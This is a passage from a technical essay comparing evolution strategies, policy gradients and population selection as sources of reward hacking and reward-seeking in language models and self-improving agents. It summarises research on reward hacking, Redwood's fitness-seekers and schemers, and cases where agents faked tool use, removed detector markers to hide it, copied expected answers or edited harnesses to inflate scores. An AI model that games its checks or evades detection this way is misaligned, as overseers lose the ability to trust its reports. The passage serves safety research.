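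If most directions have little effect on reward, ES should move randomly along them. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, predicted that after T rounds the squared distance from the starting weights would be about α²dT/N. For their model (d = 4 billion weights), with N = 30 copies and T = 100 rounds, this gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3. GRPO moved the weights only 1.0 and reached similar accuracy on the same arithmetic puzzles. When they blended the two final models' weights in various proportions, accuracy never dropped sharply, so the long random walk had not taken ES into a separate region of good solutions.

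Random movement can still have side effects. After Hoy and colleagues trained models on four tasks in a row, the ES model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%. The ES model did better at following instructions, though. For a reward-seeker, the concern would be a change in aim that doesn't affect its reward in training. ES doesn't directly select for or against such a change, so random movement could cause or reverse it. This movement is faster with a smaller population.

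Ba, Zheng and colleagues (August 2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, also found that much of the change in the weights doesn't improve performance on the task. ES moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, but the researchers could reset most of the altered weights to their original values, starting with the smallest changes, before performance on the training task fell noticeably. Unlike Hoy and colleagues, they found that the models generally kept their other abilities.

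They then varied the population size in training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The table gives the average reward after 300 updates:

| Copies per round | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.828 | 0.890 |
| 16 | 0.494 | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| 32 | 0.525 | 0.845 | 0.900 |
| 64 | 0.529 | 0.844 | 0.903 |

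Ba and colleagues conclude that larger models need smaller populations. Using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the reward by 0.035 for the smallest model and 0.003 for the largest. But the larger models had higher rewards early in training, so population size had less room to affect their rewards. Between updates 100 and 300, the middle model still improved with eight copies, while the largest did not. The results are therefore good evidence that the smallest model needs more copies than the other two, but weak evidence that the number needed falls steadily as models grow, especially as they come from one task and one family of models.

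One proposed reason for such a trend is that good variants are more common near larger models. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that random changes to a small model's weights almost never produce a specialist at a task, but specialists are common around large, well-pretrained models. Its method tries many random changes, keeps the best few models and combines their answers by voting. The method was competitive with PPO, GRPO and ES.

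Yet ES can improve a model even when every copy is worse than the original. Dailey and colleagues trained 7-billion-weight models on small Sudoku puzzles and on the arithmetic puzzle. Partway through training, almost none of the 30 copies in a round beat the model they came from, but the model kept improving. With so many weights, all random perturbations have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. The remaining differences in score still indicate which directions are better, and ES takes a much smaller step along the weighted average of the perturbations. A genetic algorithm that kept only copies better than their parent would have stopped improving. Moving the model a short way toward the single best copy, instead of averaging, also improved it, but less.

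*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct ES is ineffective and unstable for language models because so little of each step lies along the best direction, and that ES should instead search a smaller space chosen for the task. The tiny cosine between each step and the best direction isn't enough to establish this, because how much sideways movement hurts performance depends on curvature. The objection could still hold on a task with many curved directions.

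### Small advantages in ES

Noise in the scores shortens the useful part of each ES step. With standardised scores, the useful part shrinks by

(standard deviation of the copies' true averages) / (standard deviation of their measured scores)

The response to selection shrinks by the same factor. In the example with 100 episodes, where the true differences were 0.01 and the noise was 0.05, both methods progress at about a fifth of the rate they would without noise.

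Larger perturbations help because they increase the true differences between copies, but beyond some size, curvature makes the scores misleading. In the Sudoku experiment, larger perturbations trained the model better, even though smaller ones produced more copies that beat the original.

ES can also build up a small advantage over many rounds. If a typical perturbation in some direction raises the score by a, and the measured scores have a standard deviation of S, then after T rounds of N copies the expected movement in that direction, divided by the random movement, is about

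(a / S) × √(TN)

With a = 0.01 and S = 0.5, the two are equal after 2,500 evaluations, or about 83 rounds of 30 copies. Making the expected movement three times as large as the other takes nine times as many evaluations. More rounds can substitute for more copies, as long as the slope stays the same and the sideways movement does no harm. They don't give the same protection to a lone exploiter in a population of 30, since one unlucky score can remove it. If the exploit is very rare in the current model, a is usually close to zero, and even the largest practical number of rounds may not be enough.

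Scores can also be too coarse to register an advantage. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, compared pairs of copies with opposite perturbations, giving each answer a mark of right or wrong. If both copies get the same number right, the pair contributes nothing. Cho and Han estimate the chance of a tie as

1 / √(4π × B × p(1 − p) × (1 − ρ))

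where B is the number of questions, p is the model's accuracy and ρ is how strongly the two copies tend to get the same questions right. For a 1.5-billion-weight model answering 16 questions, the formula gives 19%, which matches what they measured. Two pairs both tie only about 4% of the time, so ties alone can't explain why training with two pairs failed.

Standardising the scores was the main cause. With only two pairs, it converts any gap between their results into +1 and −1, so a difference of one lucky answer causes a full-sized step. Without standardising, training no longer collapsed for any of the three model sizes on either of two tasks, and it improved the models in all but one case. Ba and colleagues found that standardising helped in their comparison, so the best choice may depend on the population size. A failure with a small population may be due to the implementation.

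Exploits that affect few questions are especially easy to miss in a small batch. If an exploit works on one question in a thousand, only 1.6% of batches of 16 contain such a question. In the rest, the exploit makes no difference to any copy's score.

### Minibatch noise and rollout noise in gradient training

Gradient training is noisy too. Each update uses a small sample of images, prompts or rooms, called a minibatch, and a different sample would give a different gradient. Reinforcement learning adds rollout noise from the agent's random actions and chance events during an episode. The digit experiment had only minibatch noise. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients from two random minibatches of 50 images had an average correlation of 39%. If each minibatch gradient is the full gradient plus independent noise, its correlation with the full gradient is about 62%. The direction used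 in ordinary gradient descent is therefore also imperfect, but it is far better than the ES estimate from 10,000 copies.

Testing competitors on the same problems can remove some of the noise. In GRPO, a hard prompt lowers the scores of the whole group of responses, so it makes little difference to the comparison. For the two robots, if room difficulty accounts for 64% of the variance in their scores, testing both in the same rooms reduces the episodes each needs for an 84% chance of a correct ranking from 5,000 to 1,800.

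The drawback of testing every copy on the same problems is that each update covers fewer of them. When Zhang and colleagues gave every ES copy its own random images instead of a shared minibatch, accuracy rose from 96.99% to 97.44%. A shared batch allows a fair comparison of copies that use an exploit with those that don't, if it contains a problem where the exploit works. Separate batches make it more likely that some copy meets such a problem, but that copy's high score may be indistinguishable from good luck.

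Rollout noise limits policy gradients in much the same way that it limits ranking. Suppose a network chooses between an exploit and honest work, and the exploit earns 0.01 more on average. If the network uses the exploit with probability p and episode scores have noise of 0.5, then after M episodes the expected push toward the exploit, divided by the random push, is about

(0.01 / 0.5) × √(M × p(1 − p))

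When p is one half, this reaches 1 after 10,000 episodes, the same total as the 5,000 episodes for each of two robots. When p is 1%, it takes about 250,000 episodes. Unless a good baseline removes some of the noise, policy gradient gains no advantage here from working on individual actions, because the episode's total reward contains the same noise.

Policy gradients may also make rare successes rarer. Ba and colleagues compared ES with GRPO, a policy-gradient method, using about the same amount of computation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and averaged the results over six tasks. GRPO raised accuracy on a single attempt from 44.1% to 47.1%, and ES raised it to 45.9%. But the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts fell from 78.6% to 77.0% with GRPO and rose to 80.4% with ES. Since ES preserved rare correct answers, it may also leave rare exploits available for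 later training, but this experiment didn't look for them.

### Which exploits noise hides

An exploit's average advantage is again qg, the fraction of episodes in which it is open times the extra reward. The next table gives the chance that an agent with the exploit outranks an otherwise identical one without it, again with noise of 0.5:

| Exploit | Average advantage | 10 episodes each | 100 episodes each |
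|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and large (q = 0.5, g = 1) | 0.5 | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Occasional and large (q = 0.1, g = 1) | 0.1 | 66% | 90% |
| Frequent and small (q = 0.5, g = 0.02) | 0.01 | 52% | 56% |
| Very rare and huge (q = 0.0001, g = 100) | 0.01 | 50% | 50.5% |

Evaluation noise does little to hide exploits that are both frequent and large, and any of the methods can select for them once some agent uses them. Noise does hide small gains, even frequent ones, unless training continues long enough for them to add up. A very rare exploit with a huge reward doesn't affect most evaluations, but when it succeeds, the agent ranks at the top. Rank-based methods discard the size of that reward, while proportional selection and unadjusted rewards let one success have a very large effect.

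Noise has an even larger effect on whether selection favours reward-seekers over agents that exploit out of habit. In the earlier example, habits that covered 90% of the open exploits earned 1.009 per episode, and pursuing reward earned 1.01. With noise of 0.5, ranking these two agents correctly 84% of the time would take 500,000 episodes each. In Kimura's model, a single reward-seeker in a population of 30, the rest habitual exploiters, would have a 3.4% chance of taking over, almost the same as a neutral variant. Noisy selection can therefore reliably fill a population with exploiters, while whether they pursue reward depends almost entirely on chance and on which kind was more common at the start.

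## Whether averaging over perturbed copies disfavours exploits

ES moves a model toward weights whose neighbourhood earns a high average reward. An exploit that needs the weights to be exactly right fails in most of the perturbed copies, so it may raise the average very little even if it earns a high reward when it works. ES could therefore be less likely than policy-gradient training to produce an agent that exploits its score. This is the main argument against the idea that evolutionary methods are worse.

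### A narrow peak and a broad hill

Suppose only one of a network's weights matters. At one value of that weight the network does honest work and earns 5. At another value, far away, it uses an exploit and earns 10, but the reward falls off ten times as quickly when the weight moves. If both bumps in the reward have the shape of a bell curve with height h and width w, copies perturbed around the top of a bump earn on average

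h × w / √(w² + σ²)

With a width of 1 for honest work and 0.1 for the exploit, this gives:

| Size of the noise (σ) | Exploit | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.07 | 4.98 |
| 0.2 | 4.47 | 4.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 4.47 |

The smoothed reward becomes higher on the honest hill once σ exceeds about 0.18, although the unperturbed exploiter still earns twice as much.

If each behaviour depends on 100 weights in this way, the losses multiply and the preference changes at a σ of only about 0.012. So even tiny noise in each weight can rule out an exploit that needs many weights to be right at once.

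These figures compare the heights of the two peaks, but where ES ends up also depends on where it starts. At σ = 0.2 the exploit is still a small peak in the smoothed reward, so a model already there could stay there. A policy gradient doesn't necessarily find the narrow peak either, because the reward barely slopes toward it from a distance. Smoothing matters most when training passes close to an exploit.

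### Networks that tolerate noise

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrated this property of ES by comparing it, on simple two-variable landscapes, with a method that climbs the slope at a single point. In one landscape, a path of rising reward grows narrower. The single-point method followed the path to the end, but ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway because too many of its perturbed copies would have fallen off further along.

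In another landscape, a strip with no reward separates the start from a region of higher reward. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the strip because some of its perturbed copies landed on the far side, while the single-point method got stuck. The noise that keeps ES away from a narrow exploit can therefore also lead it to a broad exploit that gradient training would miss.

They then tested networks of about 167,000 weights that made a simulated humanoid walk, ten trained by each of three methods: ES, TRPO (a policy-gradient method) and the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues. All the networks walked about equally well. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each network and divided the median copy's reward by the original's. The ES networks kept significantly more of their reward than the others under the noise that ES had used in training. The genetic algorithm's networks were the most fragile, even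 under the much smaller mutations they had evolved with.

This is good evidence that ES finds weights that tolerate noise, but it concerns walking, not exploits. The same noise also disturbs a network less if its weights are larger, so weight size may explain part of the difference.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that the gap between the ES and finite-difference estimates of the slope shrinks toward zero as the population grows, because the perturbations average out. Finite-difference methods use the difference between each altered copy's reward and the original's, whereas ES uses the copy's reward itself. The proof is compatible with the earlier result because it assumes that both methods use the same perturbed copies, so both follow the smoothed reward. The single-point method in the landscapes measured the slope with tiny perturbations. The protection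 against narrow exploits comes from the size of the noise and fades as σ shrinks.

### Rewarding a language model for short answers

The only direct evidence on reward hacking comes from Qiu and colleagues, who released their work in September 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion weights, to give concise answers. The reward was

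R = −|length of the response − length of the reference answer|

with length counted in characters. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the response was correct. For the prompt "Solve: 3+5=", the reference answer is "8", so "8" and "#" both earn the maximum of 0, while "The answer is 8." earns −15.

The training set had just two prompts. One asks whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, and its reference answer is "No". That answer doesn't follow from the premises, but only its length, two letters, affects the reward.

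The researchers also measured how far training had changed the model's behaviour, using the KL divergence, which is 0 if two models give every token the same probability and grows as they differ. For each token in a response, their estimate is

r − log r − 1

where r is the original model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. A token that training has made five times as likely contributes about 0.81. GRPO can include a KL penalty, which discourages this divergence with a strength β.

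With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced a model that wrote short strings of nonsensical symbols. ES, with 30 perturbed copies per round and no penalty, never did. The researchers ran each setting four times for 1,000 rounds and tested the models on eight new questions. They rescaled the rewards so that 1 is perfect and 0 means an error of 2,000 characters. The table gives means and standard deviations:

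| Training | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

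The rewards and divergences exclude the models that hacked. The top two rows therefore describe only the GRPO runs that didn't hack, and they don't show how many did. This probably explains why GRPO seems to diverge least when it has no penalty.

### What could explain the difference

Qiu and colleagues give two explanations. The first is smoothing. ES optimises over many nearby models together, and they expect that a hacked model usually won't have good models around it. The second is how each method explores. GRPO samples every token at random, so it has many chances to pick one that hacks the reward. ES varies the weights instead, and each perturbed copy always writes its most probable token.

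The second explanation could be enough on its own. Suppose the model initially has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering with a single stray symbol. GRPO samples 30 responses to a prompt in each round, so in 1,000 rounds it would sample about 30 stray symbols even if they never became more likely, and each would earn nearly the top reward. A perturbed copy under ES writes the symbol only if the noise has made it the most likely token. Researchers could separate the explanations by running ES with randomly sampled tokens, which would keep the smoothing.

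It is also unclear whether the nonsense is fragile. A model that prints one symbol whatever the question has very little to compute, so this behaviour might survive noise better than the ability to name the capital of France. On a different task, Hoy and colleagues found that GRPO's entire training moved their 4-billion-weight model a distance of 1.0, while a single ES perturbation with their σ of 0.0015 has a length of about 95. Because random noise is spread over billions of directions, the perturbation's component along the direction in which GRPO moved is only about 0.0015. The learned change is therefore still there, but the rest of the noise might interfere with it. Adding noise to one of the hacked models and reading its answers would show whether this exploit survives.

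ES may also have hacked less because it changed the model's behaviour less. With σ = 0.001, it diverged far less than GRPO. But average divergence can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO with β = 0.0167 diverged about twice as much as ES with σ = 0.0015 and didn't hack either. The learning rate matters too. At less than two thirds of the learning rate in the table, GRPO's rewards stayed close to the original model's whatever the penalty. The runs that hacked had a learning rate high enough to earn a high reward and little or no penalty.

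The exploit was also unusual in that it scored no higher than the intended behaviour. A model that gives each correct answer in its shortest form scores exactly 1, while one that prints a single symbol for all eight test questions would score 0.999. Training did not reach either score. The best average in the table, 0.919, corresponds to an error of about 160 characters per response. The result shows that ES didn't drift into nonsense when nonsense and good short answers earned almost the same reward, but not that ES would avoid an exploit that scored higher than the intended behaviour.

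The number of runs is also small. None of the table's eight ES runs produced nonsense, but if ES hacked in one run out of five on average, there would still be a 17% chance of seeing eight clean runs.

### Forgetting and drift in the comparisons of 2026

The abstract of the conference version lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that models trained with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. None of the later comparisons covered here repeats the short-answer experiment, but two measured other changes that ES makes to a model.

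Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the ES code of Qiu's team with another implementation of GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the original work, and tested it on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday situations continue. Under ES, Countdown accuracy had nearly levelled off after about 200 rounds. HellaSwag accuracy kept falling with further training and ended about 10% below its best value, whereas it stayed stable under GRPO.

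The random movement described earlier would produce this pattern, because it continues after the model has little left to learn from the puzzles. Hoy and colleagues trained a model with ES on four tasks in sequence, for 100 rounds each. Its distance from the original weights grew from 87 after the first task to 173 after the last, almost exactly as expected from random movement. When they trained for 300 rounds per task instead, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell sharply as training went on.

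They also found a lower KL divergence for ES than for GRPO on the first task they trained (0.21 against 0.38), in line with the short-answer experiment. On tasks that the model wasn't currently training on, ES had the higher divergence. Training on mathematics changed the model's behaviour on chemistry questions by 0.62 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. Averaged over three random seeds, drift on other tasks was 53% as large as drift on the trained task for ES and 23% for GRPO, though the ES figure varied a great deal between seeds. GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs, so a penalty can't explain why it drifted less on other tasks.

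These results weaken the claim about guardrails. Smoothing protects a behaviour only if losing it lowers the reward. A reward for arithmetic does not depend on whether a model refuses to help with a crime or has common sense about everyday situations, so smoothing protects neither. Neither team tested refusals, though, and the evidence on forgetting is mixed. Abdi and colleagues tracked only one older ability, and Hoy's ES model became better at following instructions even as it lost some general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues list overcoming forgetting as future work on their conference poster.

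Abdi and colleagues' results are also a reason to be careful with any single comparison of ES and GRPO. Qiu's team had reported that ES clearly beat GRPO on Countdown, with 37.3% accuracy against at most 27.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the same model, Abdi's team got 53.0% from ES and 56.4% from GRPO. GRPO also scored higher in six of their seven other comparisons, mostly by a few points. If a change of implementation can double GRPO's accuracy, it might also change how often GRPO-trained models hack.

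*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies reward hacking and compares GRPO with an evolutionary method, but that method evolves written strategies. A language model combines two parent strategies and mutates the result, and the search keeps the highest scorers. Because the method never perturbs weights or averages over copies, the comparison can't show whether smoothing disfavours exploits.

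### Exploits that survive the noise

These experiments measure nonsense answers, lost abilities or distances between weights, but none measures reward-seeking itself. An agent can avoid nonsense answers while aiming only to satisfy its grader.

Smoothing disfavours an exploit only if the exploit is more fragile than honest work. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 and survives in 90% of perturbed copies, and a copy earns nothing if its behaviour breaks. An exploit that earns 2 then has to survive in only 45% of copies to match the average for honest work. ES would favour an exploit that survives in 95% of copies even if it earned slightly less than 1.

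A general habit of pleasing the grader could be just as robust. A model might learn across thousands of tasks to flatter the person rating it, or to say that it has followed every instruction. Noise could make it lose track of a proof without stopping it from sounding confident about the answer. ES would then favour the habit of pleasing the grader over the skill of solving the problem.

Pursuing reward might help an agent cope with noise. In the simpler bandit described earlier, an inner learner had no advantage if the good arm never changed, because a fixed habit did just as well. Under ES it can have one, because ES perturbs the agent. Suppose the left arm is always good and an episode lasts 100 pulls, but the noise makes one copy in ten start on the right. Copies with a fixed habit earn 90 on average, while copies that notice the missing reward and switch after one pull earn 99.9. Noise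 in the weights has the same effect here as moving the good arm one time in ten, so ES favours a learner even though the good arm never moves.

This works only if the noise leaves intact the part of the network that does the learning. Noise might disrupt a long computation, in which the agent models its grader and plans how to satisfy it, more easily than a simple reflex. In that case smoothing would favour the reflex, and ES would produce agents that exploit by habit rather than agents that represent and pursue their score.

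Without training anything by ES, researchers could test whether a model's attention to the grader is more fragile than its coding skill. They could add increasing amounts of noise to the weights of the gpt-oss-120b model that Redwood Research trained to hack, and measure its gap in the grader's favour and its coding accuracy at each noise level.

### Why the argument doesn't extend to copying winners

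PBT scores members at their exact weights and copies the winners' weights without adding noise. In the one-weight example, the exploiter scores 10 and the honest agent 5, however narrow the exploit's peak is, because the outer loop never tests the nearby weights at which the exploit would fail.

Gradient training moves the copied weights before the next round, and a poorly chosen step could move a member off a narrow peak. But unlike random perturbations, these steps follow a gradient, which will tend to push the weights back toward the peak if the exploit also earns reward in the inner training.

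A genetic algorithm falls in between, because it scores exact weights but then mutates the copies. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution favours robust networks when mutation is heavy and no elite survives unchanged. The genetic algorithm they tested worked only with light mutation, because larger mutations too rarely preserved a network's performance. Its walkers were more fragile than those trained by policy gradient, so an evolutionary method can also give less protection against narrow exploits than gradient training does.

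Developers could add the missing selection pressure to PBT by scoring each member on the average reward of several perturbed copies. At σ = 0.2, the exploiter in the example would then score about 4.5 and the honest agent 4.9, so the outer loop would copy the honest agent. Developers would have to evaluate several copies of every member each round, and an exploit with a broad peak would still be selected.

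## Selection among trained models, checkpoints and self-modifying agents

A company that trains a language model by policy gradient also selects among whole agents. Its developers start several training runs, compare the resulting models, keep the best one and build on it. This outer loop copies the winner's exact weights, as PBT does, though the developers may not think of it as evolution.

### One development cycle

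Suppose a team has a pretrained model and four reward designs for coding tasks. They train one copy of the model with each design and save a checkpoint of each copy at five points during training, which gives them a population of 20 models. They score every checkpoint on a coding benchmark, a general knowledge test and some safety evaluations, and read samples of its work before picking one.

If the next round of training starts from the chosen checkpoint, the copying step carries over everything in that network, including habits and aims that no test measured. If the next model starts from scratch, only the reward design, data and settings carry over, as in an architecture search that discards its trained weights.

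A score of 70% on a 500-question benchmark has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the winner's lead is usually partly luck. Checkpoints from one run also share most of their training history, so the 20 candidates are more like four independent tries.

A PBT run may have a hundred members, and it typically ranks them by one score, repeatedly and without human review. The team in the example has few candidates, many scores and its own judgement. If one training run in a thousand would produce a reward-seeker, the chance that at least one of four runs does is about 0.4%, so the team will hardly ever have such a variant to choose. It can only choose among differences that training produces fairly often, but reward-seeking may be one of them. Later snapshots of o3 favoured the grader's preferences more strongly than earlier ones did, so a team choosing among them by capability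 alone would probably have picked a stronger reward-seeker.

Human judges can also reject a candidate that scores well. In CoastRunners, an outer loop that ranks boats by points would copy the one that circles, but anyone who watched it for a minute would reject it. But people can only reject the exploits they notice. Suppose 100 training runs produce 60 honest models, 30 with obvious exploits and 10 with well-hidden ones. If reviewers reject 90% of the obvious exploiters and 10% of the hidden ones, 72 models remain, of which 3 are obvious exploiters and 9 are hidden ones. The share of exploiters falls from 40% to 17%, but the share of hidden exploiters rises from 10% to 12.5%.

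In this example, the reviewers discard models and leave the rest unchanged. If they instead trained a rejected model until they had no more objections, they might turn an obvious exploiter into a hidden one.

### Agents that pursue whatever gets them selected

People who find reward-seekers plausible should find other kinds of fitness-seeker plausible too, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). All of them pursue selection or something close to it, but what gets an agent selected depends on where the selection happens:

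| What selection acts on | What the fitness-seeker aims at | What it would give up for that |
|---|---|---|
| Episode reward | Reward on the current episode | Its chance of release |
| Credit for single actions | The return on the current action | Reward credited to other actions |
| A checkpoint's evaluation results | High marks in evaluations | Training reward that doesn't affect those marks |
| Deployment | Influence over what the released system does | Reward and high marks, if earning them would get it rejected |

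Redwood has no separate category for evaluation results, but evaluation is a step toward deployment, so the same reasoning applies.

The return on an action is the discounted total of the rewards that follow it. Language models often get a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, so an agent that pursues return behaves like one that pursues episode reward. The two agents behave differently under a method like MONA, which scores actions separately. Suppose an action loses 0.2 in approval but sets up a reward of 1 two steps later, and training doesn't credit the action with that later reward. The agent that pursues episode reward takes the action, and the one that pursues return doesn't. Redwood thinks the return-seeking agent may be safer, since it could hardly seize control of anything with one action, but also thinks the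 arguments that its actions wouldn't collude are fragile.

Details of the training algorithm can also favour an aim other than reward. PPO limits how much one update can change an action's probability. Suppose one option always earns 1, which is enough to reach the limit, and another earns 20 one time in ten. The gamble has the higher average return, but training strengthens the safe option every time it is chosen and the gamble only when it earns 20, and the limit stops the larger reward from making up the difference. An agent that aimed to have its actions strengthened would choose the safe option, and could outlast an agent that aimed at return.

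An agent that wants influence in deployment is harder to find than one that wants reward now. Redwood describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker that believes the offer should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to release it, while an influence-seeker would decline. The two might also act differently when asked to check the work of another copy of themselves. A reward-seeker has no reason to hide what it finds, but an influence-seeker might worry that its report would get both copies withdrawn.

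If developers notice reward-seeking and keep selecting until they no longer see it, they may end up with an influence-seeker, or with a reward-seeker that has learned to distrust honest tests. Redwood expects competition to make this problem worse, because a company with a visibly misaligned model has to release it anyway, train against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors.

### The comparison with schemers

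Redwood argues that training may favour fitness-seekers over schemers, which want selection only as a means to something else. A schemer must also reason that it should seek selection because this serves its long-term goal, and stop if it no longer does. If seeking selection is always the best strategy in training, the condition for stopping never affects what the agent does. Training might let this reasoning fade, and a schemer that lost its original reason for seeking selection but kept seeking it would be a fitness-seeker.

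The argument works less well for influence-seekers, as Redwood concedes. An influence-seeker is willing to give up reward to stay in use, but if it never does so during training, that willingness might fade too. Developers' evaluations could preserve it by selecting for it separately, but they would do the same for a schemer's reasoning.

It is also unclear how fast unused reasoning disappears. It lasts unless something erodes it, such as a penalty on large weights or interference from new learning. The model trained with PPO on arithmetic puzzles rarely started certain types of solution by the end, but it could still finish some of them when given the beginning. A schemer's unused reasoning might also last.

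Training also doesn't have to produce fitness-seekers at all. A model with a bundle of narrower habits can earn the same reward, and so can a well-meaning model if developers remove the conflict between good behaviour and reward. Inoculation prompting tries to do this by telling the model during training that an exploit is allowed, so that using it doesn't require bad intentions. Redwood also expects real models to have mixed motives. Even a slight wish for long-term power could lead a fitness-seeker to undermine its developers when it would lose almost no reward by doing so, and its aims might change once it reflected on them. The account rests on arguments about what selection could favour, and no experiment has yet compared how often training produces each kind of model.

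### Agents that rewrite their own programs

Some recent systems automate the developer's part of the cycle. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical system that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

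Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a program built around a language model. The program, or harness, contains the tools, prompts and procedures that the model uses. Starting from one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, the system repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code.
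3. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

A language model writes the changes after seeing what went wrong, whereas a genetic algorithm's mutations are random. The model's weights stay frozen, so only the harness evolves.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that the system used for selection. It rose only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, so some of the best agent's apparent lead was probably luck.

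Most of the gain seems real, though. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, and it also beat the first agent when both ran on language models it hadn't evolved with. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample, against the first agent's 19%. An agent that had only learned to exploit one benchmark wouldn't improve like this elsewhere. Progress was slower when the same program wrote every change, or when the researchers dropped the archive and always modified the latest agent.

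Later systems changed what selection acts on. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes one of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants. An agent that wanted to be selected there would do best to write good successors, even if doing so lowered its own score. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure for proposing changes editable too, although people still fixed the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents in their main experiments. Improved procedures carried over from reviewing papers and designing robot rewards to grading mathematics, but the researchers don't claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up.

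### When the score goes up and the work doesn't

The DGM team also ran the system on a different problem, faked tool use. Its language model sometimes wrote out a test command and a passing result without running anything. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent could later read its own fake log and treat its code as having passed. The researchers scored agents on how well they avoided faking tool use, using hidden code that checked the logs for special markers.

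One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the problem. Another reached a perfect 2 after two modifications, but it had removed the markers that the detector relied on, against its instructions. The fake tool use continued, and the detector could no longer detect it. The researchers caught this by reading the archive's record of changes. They also found that such exploits were more common when they didn't hide the scoring code.

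*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports similar cases in other self-improving loops. Agents found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. The copying was discovered because they passed a test case that no agent could pass without cheating. In another case, a change brought the agent's wording closer to what an AI judge rated highly, and its score rose although it was no better at finding defects.

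In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined how common such changes are by having a language model audit the published runs of five systems. They count an edit as tampering if it breaks a rule about how the system should run, score, select or record its agents. For example, one two-line edit overwrites the measured accuracy with a perfect score. The auditor flagged at least one problem in 63% of the DGM's iterations and 74% of those in *Hyperagents*. The rate was 18% for AFlow, which searches over workflows, and 85% for ADAS. A fixed program writes the new agents in ADAS, so the problem can occur without self-modification.

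These percentages don't measure how often agents cheat, because the labels don't depend on intent or on whether an edit helped the agent's score. The auditor also makes mistakes. In tests with planted edits, it found 75% of the bad ones and flagged 6% of the harmless ones, and a large change gives it many chances for a false alarm. Wang and colleagues found that tampering often persisted in the best agent's line of descent, but it could have persisted only because it was inherited along with useful edits.

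### Drift measured against a control

Agents can also become less safe without anyone scoring them on safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared agents before and after they had evolved in various ways. One coding agent spent three rounds summarising strategies from its own attempts at SWE-bench tasks. Adding those strategies to its prompt, without changing its weights, reduced the share of harmful code requests it refused from 99.4% to 54.4%.

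AFlow's search produced a similar drop. The researchers let it optimise a workflow for ordinary programming problems, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow makes three attempts at each request and then picks one, often the most detailed. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the workflow refused only when all three did, it would refuse

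0.363³ = 4.8%

of requests, which is close to the measured figure. Attempts at the same request aren't really independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that the drop needs no change in what the model is aiming at. Selection favoured a procedure that helps with programming, and the loss of refusals came along with it.

A third experiment is closer to reward-seeking. In 40 situations from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, Shao and colleagues gave models a memory of past cases and the rating each action had received. Leading models chose the action with the best past ratings more than 60% of the time, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. Without the memory, none of the models did so. In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It then started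 offering refunds freely.

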